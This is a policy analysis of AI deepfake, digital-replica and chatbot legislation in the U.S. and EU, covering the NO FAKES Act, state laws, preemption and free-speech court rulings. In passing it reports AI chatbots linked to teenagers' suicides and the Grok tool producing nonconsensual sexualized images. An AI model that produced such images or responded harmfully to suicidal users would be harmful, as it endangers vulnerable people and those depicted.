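Performers worried instead that they might sign away their own replicas. Actors were on strike in 2023, partly over whether studios could make background actors give up their likenesses "in perpetuity". *NO FAKES Act* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Locke Lord, said the draft would prevent this. For a license, the draft required either a lawyer and a written agreement or a union contract. But it set no time limit, so an actor with a lawyer could still have signed a license that lasted forever.

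Rothman, the law professor who later criticized Tennessee's bill, argued in *Draft Digital Replica Bill Risks Living Performers' Rights over AI-Generated Replacements* (2023) that some of the draft's provisions endangered performers, even though its stated aim was to stop AI copies from replacing them. The 2024 bill dealt with the most obvious problem by limiting licenses from living adults to ten years and barring people from transferring the right outright while alive. It dropped the draft's requirement of a lawyer. It also let a studio keep using an authorized replica after the license ends, as long as it stays within the original terms, so a finished film would not have to be re-edited.

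Under the committee's 2026 text, an agent can no longer sign for a living adult, and creditors can't take over the right in a bankruptcy. The text also covers resemblance in more detail. It would shield a company that generates a face for a billboard from liability if the face happened to match a nurse with no public following, but not if it matched a film star. This is the only provision that gives famous people a stronger claim, and it applies only when the resemblance is coincidental.

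The 2023 draft already let a record company with an exclusive contract for a singer's services sue over a replica of her voice. The 2024 bill extended this power to companies with an exclusive license to distribute her recordings, a power Tennessee had given them four months before. Film studios have no equivalent power, but the Motion Picture Association, which opposed Tennessee's bill, endorses the federal bill. Its exception for films about real people resembles the one Tennessee's legislators added to theirs, and allows some fictionalization.

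The 2023 draft gave heirs rights for 70 years after a person's death. Versions since 2024 have given them ten years, renewable in five-year periods if they keep using the person's voice or likeness publicly. The committee's text restores some of the lost protection, since having an old album or film on sale is enough to count as use. Estates of people who died more than ten years ago also get a short period in which to register. Elvis Presley's heirs could register then and keep the federal right until 2047, provided his recordings stay on sale.

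These last provisions have much more to do with the music business than with deepfake victims in general. The Recording Academy describes two years of lobbying for the bill, including meetings with 40 members of Congress the day after it honored two of the lead sponsors. The 2023 draft already covered everyone and included special rules for recording artists, so the later scandals don't explain either feature.

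### Which state laws would survive

The 2023 draft would have left every other law on the subject in place. Versions since 2024 would override state claims that protect a person's voice and likeness against a digital replica "in an expressive work". The bill doesn't define that phrase, which clearly includes songs and films and might include a fake photograph posted to embarrass someone.

The clause preserves claims about digital replicas that were already available under state law on January 2, 2025. It also preserves claims under state statutes of any date that specifically regulate election-related replicas or replicas of sexually explicit conduct. Most of the election and sexual-deepfake laws would therefore survive, including the election laws that Maryland and Louisiana passed in 2026. Criminal laws such as Michigan's are probably safe too, because the clause refers to causes of action,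 which ordinarily means grounds for a lawsuit.

The exception for sexual deepfakes does not clearly cover an ordinary topless picture. It uses a definition from the federal law on child sexual abuse material, which covers sex acts and the lascivious display of the genitals, pubic area or anus. If a state had passed a law in 2026 that let women sue over fake nudes of any kind, a defendant could argue that federal law overrides the part about toplessness. A court might instead find that the whole statute survives because it is about sexual deepfakes.

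Minnesota's ban on nudification tools is more vulnerable to preemption. The 2024 bill spared all state claims against distributors of tools that can make replicas, but the 2025 bill spared only claims that existed on January 2, 2025. Minnesota acted in May 2026, so its law would have to rely on the exception for sexually explicit conduct, but its definition of intimate parts covers much more than such conduct. If Congress passed the bill, xAI could argue preemption in its lawsuit, though it would still have to persuade a judge that nudified pictures are expressive works and that Minnesota's law protects likeness rights in the sense Congress meant.

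Blackburn's office describes the clause as "preempting future state laws", but it would also preempt some existing ones. The sponsors chose the cutoff date of January 2, 2025 five months in advance, and kept it in 2026, when it was well over a year in the past.

States would mainly lose the ability to improve on the federal right. A state that wanted to let people sue over a privately made fake film, or over a general voice-cloning service used to make fake songs, might be preempted from doing so even though the federal law did not cover the harm. So if a vivid case or a lobbyist leads Congress to leave a gap in the federal text, preemption could make that gap last longer than it would in a state statute.

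### Free speech and the Senate floor

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, accepts that deceptive replicas raise concerns for performers and other public figures. But it argues in its 2024 publication *NO FAKES Act* that people often use others' images in news, commentary and art, and that the First Amendment lets them do so without permission or payment. A general right to authorize replicas reverses this default by requiring speakers to fit within an exception.

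The sponsors reply that the bill excludes news, documentary, criticism, satire and parody. But the 2024 rewrite made these exceptions harder to use. The draft protected a replica "used for purposes of comment, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody". The later texts require the use to be consistent with the public interest in "bona fide" work of that kind, and a replica in a news report must be relevant to the story. It may be unclear to a comedian who decides whether a joke is bona fide. The 2026 revisions improved the procedure for disputing takedowns but barely changed this wording. The exceptions are still stronger than Tennessee's in one respect, because most apply without the defendant having to prove that the First Amendment protects the use.

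Sixteen senators backed the bill when it reached the Senate Judiciary Committee, up from four in 2024, and its supporters had begun to describe it differently. Coons said it was for everyone, "no matter if you're Taylor Swift or an 8th grader in Wilmington". Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) presented it as part of broader efforts on children's safety. The committee approved the bill by a unanimous voice vote on June 18, 2026. However, Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026) reports that Republican senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns, and that the Democrat Alex Padilla noted the obligations on platforms. According to Donaldson, the senators who doubted that the bill protected legitimate speech agreed to work with its sponsors before it reached the floor.

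That work evidently did not satisfy Cruz. On September 30 he blocked the bill on the Senate floor, which one senator can do when a colleague asks to pass a bill without a full vote, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which cites Politico. Speech may not have been his only reason, since Raw Story describes a long-running rift between him and Blackburn over how to regulate AI. The House Judiciary Committee had not taken up the companion bill by late June. Like the DEFIANCE bill, NO FAKES will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

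Cruz also sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers only intimate images and took 11 months from introduction to signature. In *Salazar, Dean, Blackburn, Coons, Bipartisan Colleagues Reintroduce NO FAKES Act* (Office of Representative Maria Salazar), the House sponsors present the broader NO FAKES Act as building on that success, but Congress has not passed it after roughly three years of work. If narrow bills are generally easier to pass, the laws in force could look narrow even where legislators had proposed broad ones. Two federal bills are too few to establish this pattern, and Cruz's quarrel with Blackburn may have hindered the NO FAKES Act as much as its breadth did.

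## Vivid harms without laws, and laws without vivid harms

The Biden robocall, the fake Drake song and the Swift images are famous partly because laws and bills followed them. Anyone who starts from a law and looks for a striking case behind it will usually find one, so these examples can't show that vividness led to the legislation. A fairer comparison also includes vivid harms that legislators mostly left alone and laws that no famous victim prompted.

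| | Many or far-reaching AI-specific laws | Few or none |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid cases | Sexual deepfakes, election deepfakes, companion chatbots | Scams that use cloned voices or faces |
| No famous case | Colorado's 2024 law on automated decisions, rules on state agencies' own use of AI | Software that screens tenants or loan applicants |

The sorting is rough, since a few states do have laws on AI scams and Colorado's law never took effect. Hindsight also affects it, because a harm looks more vivid once victims' families have appeared at bill signings. But if vividness determined which laws pass, there would be as many laws on AI scams as on sexual deepfakes, and Colorado would not have passed its law.

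### Cloned voices and a fake video call

Jennifer DeStefano of Scottsdale, Arizona, answered her phone and heard what sounded like her teenage daughter pleading for her life. A man threatened to harm the girl unless he got $50,000. According to The Independent's *Mother testifies about fearing her daughter was kidnapped*, the voice was a clone, and within five minutes DeStefano found her daughter, safe with her father. She testified about the call to a Senate subcommittee on June 13, 2023. The hearing record, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2023), lists her as a victim of an "AI Deepfake Kidnapping / Extortion Scam".

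The case was well suited to moving legislators, because a mother was telling senators about a threat to her child. *Scottsdale mom testifies about ‘terrorizing’ AI scam* reports that Jon Ossoff, who chaired the hearing, said the Senate had an obligation to legislate against such scams. That November, another Senate committee heard from a Philadelphia lawyer whom a scammer had targeted in 2020 with his son's voice (Schildhorn, 2023, *Testimony before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*). Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill against AI impersonation only in December 2025, and Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act* (2025) showed no progress on it by May 2026.

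DeStefano testified that the police treated the call as a prank and saw no crime, because no money had changed hands and nobody had kidnapped anyone. They were probably wrong, since federal law makes it a crime to threaten to kidnap or injure someone in an interstate call in order to extort money, whether or not anyone pays. Her case is therefore weak evidence of a gap in the statutes, but it shows that an old law helps little if the police don't think of using it.

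The fraud on the engineering firm Arup is a closer comparison because it came to light within days of the robocall and the Swift images. Hong Kong police received the report on January 29, 2024, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). A finance employee had joined a video call in which everyone else, including the firm's chief financial officer, was a fake made from video and audio that the scammers found on YouTube. The employee put aside his initial suspicions and sent $25.6 million in 15 transfers, Fortune (2024) reports. The police had made no arrests by early February.

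Three AI fakes made news within about two weeks, and states went on to pass dozens of laws on two of the subjects but only a few on the third. The cases differ in other ways, though. The Arup fraud took place abroad, and its victim was a company that the police did not name at first, which made the victim less identifiable. DeStefano's case has none of these drawbacks, and it did not lead to many laws either.

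### What the scam laws add

Some states did act. MultiState's *States Rush to Criminalize AI-Powered Fraud* (2025), which uses the Arup case as its main example, lists New Hampshire among the first to make deepfake fraud a separate crime. The state's 2024 law makes it a felony to create or share a deepfake of someone with intent to extort, defame or otherwise harm that person. This fits a scammer who threatens to publish a fake of his victim. It fits the usual voice scam badly, because the scammer copies one person, such as a grandson, to take money from another, such as his grandmother. The Arup scammers had no evident wish to harm the executive they copied, so they might fall outside the law too.

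Pennsylvania's July 2025 law avoids this problem. It covers forged likenesses made to injure, exploit or scam people, and Insurance Journal (2025) gives the example of a grandchild's faked voice. Washington State also passed a general law on forged likenesses that year, as Crowell & Moring's *Forged Faces, Real Liability* (2025) describes. Virginia's governor signed a bill making it a misdemeanor to use synthetic media in any fraud, but it could take effect only if legislators passed it again in 2026.

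In New Jersey, a vivid case of one harm helped to pass a law that covers quite different ones. A high school student whom classmates had targeted with sexual deepfakes campaigned for the law, which makes it a crime to create a deepfake in order to commit another crime, including fraud. The governor at first sent the bill back over constitutional concerns, but the amended version was still broad.

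Twelve other states had bills on fraudulent deepfakes in spring 2025. By August 2026, a later New York bill against impersonating someone electronically to defraud or threaten them had failed, and a later California bill on false impersonation with digital replicas had not passed either chamber, according to Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

The simplest explanation is that fraud was already illegal. Tricking a company out of $25.6 million by posing as its finance chief is a crime whether the scammer uses a deepfake or a forged letter. Utah's legislators took this view when they provided that using AI is no defense under the state's consumer protection laws. A separate deepfake offense can still add a charge or a longer sentence, and can cover someone who clones a voice but never makes the call.

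These additions help only when there is someone to prosecute. The National Consumers League (2025), an advocacy group, calls current legislation "not yet comprehensive" and cites forecasts that AI-driven fraud losses could reach $40 billion by 2027. Most of those losses would come from conduct that is already illegal. Scammers hide their phone numbers and often work from other countries, so another state felony is unlikely to deter many of them.

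The lack of new laws on scams therefore leaves little gap. It is still evidence that a vivid case is not enough to produce a law, and it suggests that legislators sometimes check whether an older statute covers the harm. Sexual deepfakes were different, because many revenge-porn laws applied only to real pictures.

### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 became law in 2024 without a vivid case like DeStefano's behind it. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that are a substantial factor in important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment of a protected group by software. Companies that used them also had to run risk-management programs and assess each system's likely effects.

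This kind of harm is hard to picture. A woman rejected by a hiring program usually doesn't know why, and even if she did, one rejection wouldn't prove discrimination. The pattern appears only when someone compares many applicants. So Colorado shows that a legislature can pass a broad AI law without a striking case.

Colorado had trouble keeping the law, however. Governor Jared Polis signed it with "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. Attempts to amend it failed in the regular session of 2025 and again in a special session. Legislators managed only to move the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, as Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* reports. In May 2026, weeks before the new date, they replaced the law.

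The new law, SB 26-189, still covers a wide range of decisions but requires much less of companies, relying on notice, record-keeping and human review. It drops the duty of care, the risk programs and the impact assessments, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). CFO Dive reports that it also removes every reference to algorithmic discrimination, a term xAI had called unconstitutionally vague when it sued in April.

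The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, but enforcement may start later. According to LawFuel, a court order in the xAI case suspends enforcement of both the old law and the new one until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI does not have to make that request until the state finishes its rules. The attorney general proposed those rules in August. At the October 26 hearing, business groups asked for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

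Other states did not follow Colorado. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) found bills closely modeled on Colorado's in Georgia, Illinois, Iowa and Maryland. Three of the four had died in committee by June 2025, and Illinois's was still pending. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, but the governor vetoed it. In 2026, New York bills requiring landlords and banks to test their screening software for discrimination failed, as did a Virginia bill requiring a person to review automated refusals of credit. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) describes a "near total collapse" of broad rules on algorithmic discrimination.

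A famous victim might have helped these bills, since a rejected tenant on the evening news is harder to vote against than a statistical disparity. But the bills also put costly duties on employers, banks and landlords, all of whom have lobbyists, while most deepfake laws put duties on people who make fake nudes, who have no lobbyists. Colorado's law became narrower without a vivid case, which is evidence against the premise that vividness is what makes AI laws narrow.

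### Companion chatbots

On May 29, 2026, about two weeks after replacing the AI law, Polis signed the Chatbot Safety Act. The same legislature had weakened protection against a harm that is hard to see and added it for one that is easy to see. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports on the family of Juliana, a girl from Thornton, Colorado, who started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

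Companion chatbots hold personal, often emotional conversations with their users. New York and California passed the first laws on them in 2025. Babwah Brennen counted more than 100 bills in the first half of 2026, of which 14 became law, in six states under Democratic control and eight under Republican. Most build on the two earlier laws, which require operators to tell users that they are not talking to a person and to have a plan for users who express thoughts of suicide. California added limits on chatbot sessions in September (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). Maria Raine, whose son Adam died by suicide in 2025, held his photograph at an event for the new laws (Education Week, *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media*, 2026). New York's governor signed another child-safety law on chatbots in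 October (Holt, *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law*, 2026).

Outside deepfakes, this is the best example of vivid cases leading to laws, but the teenagers' deaths were not the only reason for the wave. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws he considered too burdensome, but the order said child safety should be left to the states. This gave legislators who wanted to pass an AI bill in 2026 a political reason to choose one on child safety. Babwah Brennen thinks the subject would have drawn much attention anyway.

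The laws vary in the products they cover. California's 2025 law exempts customer-service bots, video game characters and voice assistants like those in smart speakers, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). The exemptions have limits. Game characters, for example, are exempt only if they can't discuss self-harm or hold a conversation about anything outside the game. A Utah law covers only mental-health chatbots, so it wouldn't cover a general assistant that a teenager treats as a therapist.

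A chatbot law limited to apps sold as companions would have missed one of the best-known cases, because Adam Raine was using ChatGPT, a general assistant. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Colorado's law covers general-purpose conversational services offered to the public and requires them to estimate users' ages, protect minors and respond to crises. McQue reports that technology firms, including Google, have helped states write chatbot rules while seeking wording that would exempt some of their main products. When a chatbot law leaves out a common product, lobbying is a more likely cause than the details of any one death.

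Intent requirements exclude more cases than the definitions do. Texas prohibits developing or deploying AI to intentionally incite self-harm, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the company can't cure, according to Law360's *2025 State AI Laws Expand Liability, Raise Insurance Risks* (2025). New Hampshire's law on chatbots and children also requires intent. Companies almost never intend their products to respond badly to a suicidal teenager, so neither law would do much about the deaths that made the subject urgent. New York's 2025 law doesn't require intent, and a company without a crisis protocol can owe $15,000 a day.

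Stricter proposals did not become law. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, and an Illinois bill against manipulative features in companion products failed.

### How often bills pass

Counts of bills by subject offer a broader test. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) gives these figures for part of that year:

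| Subject | Bills introduced | Signed into law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 301 | 68 | 23% |
| State agencies' use of AI | 64 | 13 | 20% |
| AI in health care | 83 | 9 | 11% |
| All AI bills | 1,080 | Not given | Under 11% |

MultiState also gives 68 as the number of *sexual* deepfake laws. This is probably a mistake, since its own list of deepfake laws includes several on digital replicas. But 68 is about right as the total for all deepfake laws, because MultiState's later report, *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, counts 67 among the year's 144 AI laws.

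Deepfake bills passed at a far higher rate than other AI bills. If under 11% of all the AI bills passed, then at most 50 of the 779 that were not about deepfakes did, or about 6%. MultiState puts the usual passage rate for state bills on any subject at under 15%, so deepfake bills passed more often than ordinary legislation, and other AI bills passed much less often.

However, bills on state agencies' use of AI passed almost as often as deepfake bills, even though no famous victim motivates a requirement that an agency list its software. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *What Will Drive State AI Legislation in 2025?*, predicted "easy wins" for both subjects because bans on sexual deepfakes of children and rules for the government itself attract little formal opposition. Her explanation fits both rows of the table and the poor record of bills like Colorado's, while vividness fits only the first row.

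In 2026 fewer than 14% of chatbot bills had passed by July, only slightly above the 12% for all AI bills in 2025. The deaths seem to have prompted many bills without making each one much more likely to pass. But legislators often introduce several competing bills and pass one, so the share of states that passed a law is higher. Engine, a group that represents startups, found chatbot bills in 34 states in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), and by Babwah Brennen's count roughly two in five of those states passed a law.

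Other counts by subject are less reliable. CAID reports that bills on elections and intimate images succeed more often than general ones on fraud and impersonation, and attributes this to concrete harm, identifiable victims and familiar legal models. Scam bills have all three, so by this explanation they should pass easily too. CAID also records only about 23 enacted deepfake laws since 2019, roughly a tenth of the number Ballotpedia's counts imply. Dawson and colleagues list 53 bills on intimate images and child abuse material in 2025, with none signed by June 27, but Ballotpedia found 42 new laws on sexual deepfakes in the first half of that year.

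### The European Union's amendment

In 2026, the EU amended its AI Act to ban nudification apps, a vivid harm, and to postpone duties that address more diffuse harms. The ban applies from December 2, 2026. The postponed duties cover high-risk systems, which include those used in education, employment and critical infrastructure. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but will now apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028, for AI built into products as a safety component.

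The ban for the humiliated women and the delay for the job applicants began separately, although the contrast may look like an effect of salience. The European Commission proposed the amendment on November 19, 2025, as part of a program to make European business more competitive, according to its *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an account by the law firm Taylor Wessing, gives the reasons as late technical standards, unclear governance and higher-than-expected compliance costs. None of this had to do with a scandal, and the proposal came before the Grok images.

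The ban came out of that scandal. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* links it directly to Grok. According to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*, members of the European Parliament treated the ban as non-negotiable in their talks with the Council, which represents national governments.

The parts had different causes but were negotiated together, and the red line probably linked them. Governments that wanted the delay had to accept the ban, and they had little time because the high-risk rules would have started in August without an agreement. A first attempt failed in April, and negotiators reached a deal on May 7 after nine hours of talks. Parliament then approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. In Kingdon's terms, the scandal was the problem, and a bill that had to pass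 by summer opened the policy window. The ban might have taken years as a separate law.

Critics said the delay showed Europe caving in to Big Tech, according to Reuters (2026). The scandal didn't cause the delay, because the Commission had already asked for one, but it may have made the package easier to support. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, praised the ban at length after the vote, while the other, Arba Kokalari, celebrated "pressing the pause button on the AI Act".

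There is also a practical reason why one part could start sooner than the other. Companies need detailed standards to show that a hiring system is safe, and those weren't ready. A ban on using AI to undress people in images without their consent needs much less preparation.

Accounts of the ban's scope differ. The Next Web describes a ban on tools whose primary purpose is to undress people, which would leave out a general chatbot like Grok. The official summary, the European Parliament's *AI Act*, describes a broader ban that would cover Grok. Under it, providers may not sell a system that creates such images, video or audio unless it has adequate technical safeguards. Both versions concern intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, so they may not cover the bikini pictures that made up much of the scandal.

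## Other explanations for narrow laws

Laws can become narrow without a vivid case, as Colorado's AI law did when legislators cut it back. For deepfakes, the most obvious reason is free-speech law, since nearly all deepfake laws restrict what people may make or publish. Legislators may also leave out harms that older laws cover, pass narrow bills because broad ones fail, or copy a narrow law from another state. Any of these could produce gaps that a famous case seems to have caused.

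### Lies and invented images

American courts apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to most laws that restrict speech because of its content. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that no measure less restrictive of speech would work. Few laws pass this test. Legislators can more freely regulate fraud, defamation, obscenity and a few other long-established categories of speech, because these get much less protection.

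The First Amendment has no general exception for lies. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor, and prosecutors charged him under a federal law that made such claims a crime. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck the law down. Four justices noted that a public database of recipients could expose liars without punishing anyone, and two others thought the law covered too many lies that did little harm. In 2013 Congress replaced it with a law that covers only people who lie about medals to get money or another tangible benefit.

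Much the same happened with sexual images. In 1996 Congress banned pictures that appeared to show a minor in a sexual situation, even if no child had taken part. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), partly because making such pictures has no direct victim. Mai and colleagues summarize the ruling as protecting purely synthetic images unless they are obscene or depict an actual, identifiable child. Congress then limited the ban on synthetic images to obscene ones in the PROTECT Act of 2003.

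*Ashcroft* and *Alvarez* each led Congress to replace a broad law with a narrower one. *Alvarez* gives the drafter of a deepfake bill a reason to require harm, or at least intent to cause it, and *Ashcroft* gives a reason to require an identifiable person. Laws on sexual deepfakes of adults protect only identifiable people, but a cautious lawyer would have added that condition anyway, so it doesn't by itself show that the cases of Taylor Swift or Elliston Berry influenced the laws.

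### Gaps that make judges suspicious

Free-speech law doesn't always push legislators toward narrower laws, because judges also distrust laws that cover too little. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Assn* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. The state argued that the games made children aggressive, but the law didn't restrict cartoons and other media that might have the same effect, and it let parents and other relatives buy the games. The Court called the law "wildly underinclusive". Such gaps suggest that the state isn't really pursuing its stated purpose and may just dislike certain speakers.

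Texas's ban on deceptive election videos has a similar weakness. If the law is meant to keep elections honest, a defendant could ask why the same lie is legal as a sound recording. So a drafter thinking about court challenges would have had a reason to cover every medium.

A court may uphold a speech restriction despite gaps in what it covers. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Court upheld a rule that barred judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign money, even though their committees could ask and the candidates could send thank-you notes. The majority held that a state need not address every part of a problem "in one fell swoop" and may start with its most pressing concerns. This is compatible with *Brown*, because a court can accept a gap if the state has a good reason for drawing the line there. A news story about a video would be a weak reason to cover only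 video.

### Four election laws in court

Opponents have challenged the election-deepfake laws of three states on free-speech grounds.

| Law | Whom it restricts | Latest ruling | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655 (2024) | Large platforms that host deceptive election material | Conflicts with Section 230 (August 2025) | State has appealed |
| California AB 2839 (2024) | People who distribute deceptive election material | Violates the First Amendment (August 2025) | State may not enforce it against the three plaintiffs |
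| Hawaii Act 191 (2024) | People who recklessly distribute deceptive political material | Violates the First Amendment (January 2026) | Permanently blocked |
| Minnesota's law (2023) | People who distribute realistic fakes to influence elections | No ruling on free speech | In force, with two lawsuits unresolved |

California's AB 2655 would have made large platforms block certain deepfakes of candidates. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California barred the state from enforcing it against X and the video platform Rumble because of Section 230, a federal law that protects websites that host users' posts. Judge John Mendez therefore did not need to decide whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment. In January 2026 the state asked a federal appeals court to reinstate the law, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California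 AG Over Deep Fake Law*.

State deepfake laws mostly punish the people who make and share fakes, and do little about the sites that host them. Vivid cases may be part of the reason, since the villain of a news story is usually a person, but Section 230 also limits states' power over websites. Congress passed Section 230 and can override it, so it could order sites to remove intimate images in the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

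AB 2839 dealt with individuals. It covered fakes of election officials, ballots, voting machines and polling places as well as candidates, and anyone who received one could sue. The legislature's findings cited the Biden robocall, so here a vivid case supported a broad law. Governor Gavin Newsom also had in mind a parody by Christopher Kohls, in which an AI version of Kamala Harris's voice says she is the candidate because Biden exposed his senility. Elon Musk shared it without the parody label. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a page by Kohls's lawyers, says that Newsom found Musk's post misleading and signed a bill to outlaw it. But when Mendez asked whether AB 2839 covered the video, the state's lawyer took no position.

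In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections but struck down AB 2839 because of its methods. The law punished content "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate, even if nobody was harmed, and it did not cover flattering fakes, which amounts to favoring one viewpoint. California asked him to save the law by deleting the rules on disclaimer size. He answered that the remainder would be underinclusive, because it would require labels on satire but not on more harmful fakes meant to deceive. For this point he cited *Williams-Yulee*, in which the Supreme Court had upheld a rule despite a gap in its coverage.

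His order stops only state officials from enforcing the law, and only against Kohls, the satirical site the Babylon Bee and one other plaintiff. Private citizens could still try to sue other people under the law, though another judge would probably follow his reasoning.

Hawaii's law was broad in other ways. It applied from February of every even-numbered year until the November election, covered ballot questions, and required only recklessness. In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii followed Mendez on most points. The state's expert agreed that teaching voters to recognize deepfakes would help, but said it would take more resources than a ban. Judge Shanlyn Park replied that the First Amendment doesn't let a state restrict speech for the sake of efficiency. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) welcomed the ruling as a victory for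 satire.

Park also noted that the record didn't show whether Hawaii's legislators had considered any actual deepfake or any alternative to restricting speech. Hawaii passed a broad law with no vivid case on record, and California passed a broad law after citing the robocall. Two laws are too few to settle much, but they give no sign that the robocall made California's law narrower.

Minnesota's law has lasted longer, mostly for procedural reasons. Kohls sued with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's unlabeled post of the Harris video. Franson had voted for the law in 2023 and waited 16 months to challenge it. The appeals court refused to suspend the law in February 2026 because of that delay, according to the ruling quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). The court later declined to rehear the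 case, which is on hold for possible coordination with a separate suit by X, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

X's suit has not produced a free-speech ruling either. In July 2025 the trial court paused X's constitutional claims to wait for the Kohls appeal (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). In December it rejected X's Section 230 claim because X had not shown that the law could harm it in a way that would entitle it to sue (Weld, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, 2025). That ruling did not address the First Amendment (MediaPost, *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*).

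The appeals court narrowed the Minnesota law in practice by holding that Kohls's labeled videos aren't deepfakes under the statute, because a reasonable person wouldn't mistake an announced parody for real speech. Minnesota's ban supposedly covers even fakes that carry a warning, but on this reading a clear parody label can be enough to make a video legal.

### What free-speech law does and doesn't explain

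Laws on political speech, which courts protect most, are generally the narrowest, as we would expect if free-speech law were the main reason for narrow laws. Election laws often have time limits, intent requirements or exceptions for labeled fakes, while laws on sexual deepfakes apply all year and protect people who are not candidates. A guest on MPR News (2026) thought Minnesota's ban on nudification tools would probably be much easier to defend than California's election law. In xAI's challenge to that ban, the trial judge wrote that the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, although an appeals court later blocked the ban temporarily.

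The drafting of state laws also provides direct evidence that free speech concerns can limit their scope. Tennessee's legislators added exemptions after film studios objected on those grounds, and Georgia's stopped short of a broad law on AI in campaigns for the same reason.

Strict scrutiny explains the details of these laws less well. It gives no reason to cover video but not sound, as Texas does, and *Brown* counts against doing so. Mendez suggested several ways to narrow California's law. The state could limit it to lies that actually interfere with voters or intimidate them, or to false statements about when, where and how to vote. It could also allow only candidates who had been harmed to sue. Mendez did not suggest a shorter period before the election, although drafters have often defended time limits on free-speech grounds.

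Most states protect candidates, which fits only the last of these suggestions. They have done little about lies that keep people from voting, where Mendez thought a law would be safest. A legislature guided mainly by the courts would have done more about those lies and less to protect candidates.

Most of 2024's election-deepfake laws passed before Mendez first suspended AB 2839 that October, so their drafters could read *Alvarez* but had to guess how judges would apply it to AI. If court rulings limit the scope of deepfake laws, later laws should look more like the ones Mendez recommended. Maryland's 2026 law does, since it requires harm to a voter or a ballot petition and has the state correct false claims about voting, but Louisiana's laws from the same spring don't.

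Chris McIsaac, a researcher quoted in R Street Institute's *Few protections for elected officials targeted by deepfakes*, thinks the First Amendment problems with bans leave states with disclosure rules. That would explain why 28 of the 31 states with election-deepfake laws chose disclosure. But the judges in California and Hawaii also objected to mandatory labels. Hawaii's law required a video's disclaimer to stay on screen throughout, in letters as large as the largest text. Both judges thought forcing a label onto satire would "kill the joke". A short label on a paid ad may be more likely to survive in court, since judges have long accepted rules requiring campaign ads to identify who paid for them.

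### Harms that older laws cover

Kramer faced action under seven older laws over the Biden robocall, and fraud law already covers most AI scams. Perhaps legislators left out harms like these because they saw no need for a new law. If so, the gaps should be mostly harmless, and the older laws should come up in bill analyses and hearings.

Hawaii's election-fraud statute shows how much an old law can cover. It already prohibits knowingly publishing false information about when, where and how to vote, or about a candidate's withdrawal. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii treated this as a reason to strike down the state's deepfake law, since the state hadn't shown that existing laws were inadequate. The election-fraud statute doesn't need to mention AI to cover a cloned voice that announces the wrong polling date, though it might not cover the robocall's actual message, which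 only urged people to save their votes.

This explanation is much weaker for other harms. Mendez listed privacy claims, copyright and defamation as existing remedies for people whose reputations suffer from altered pictures. But copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it, so the person in the picture often has no copyright claim. Public figures must meet a high standard to win a defamation case. Sabrina Javellana gave up on suing because of the cost. The court in the Hawaii case did not find that older laws were good enough. The state had the burden of proof and offered no evidence on the point.

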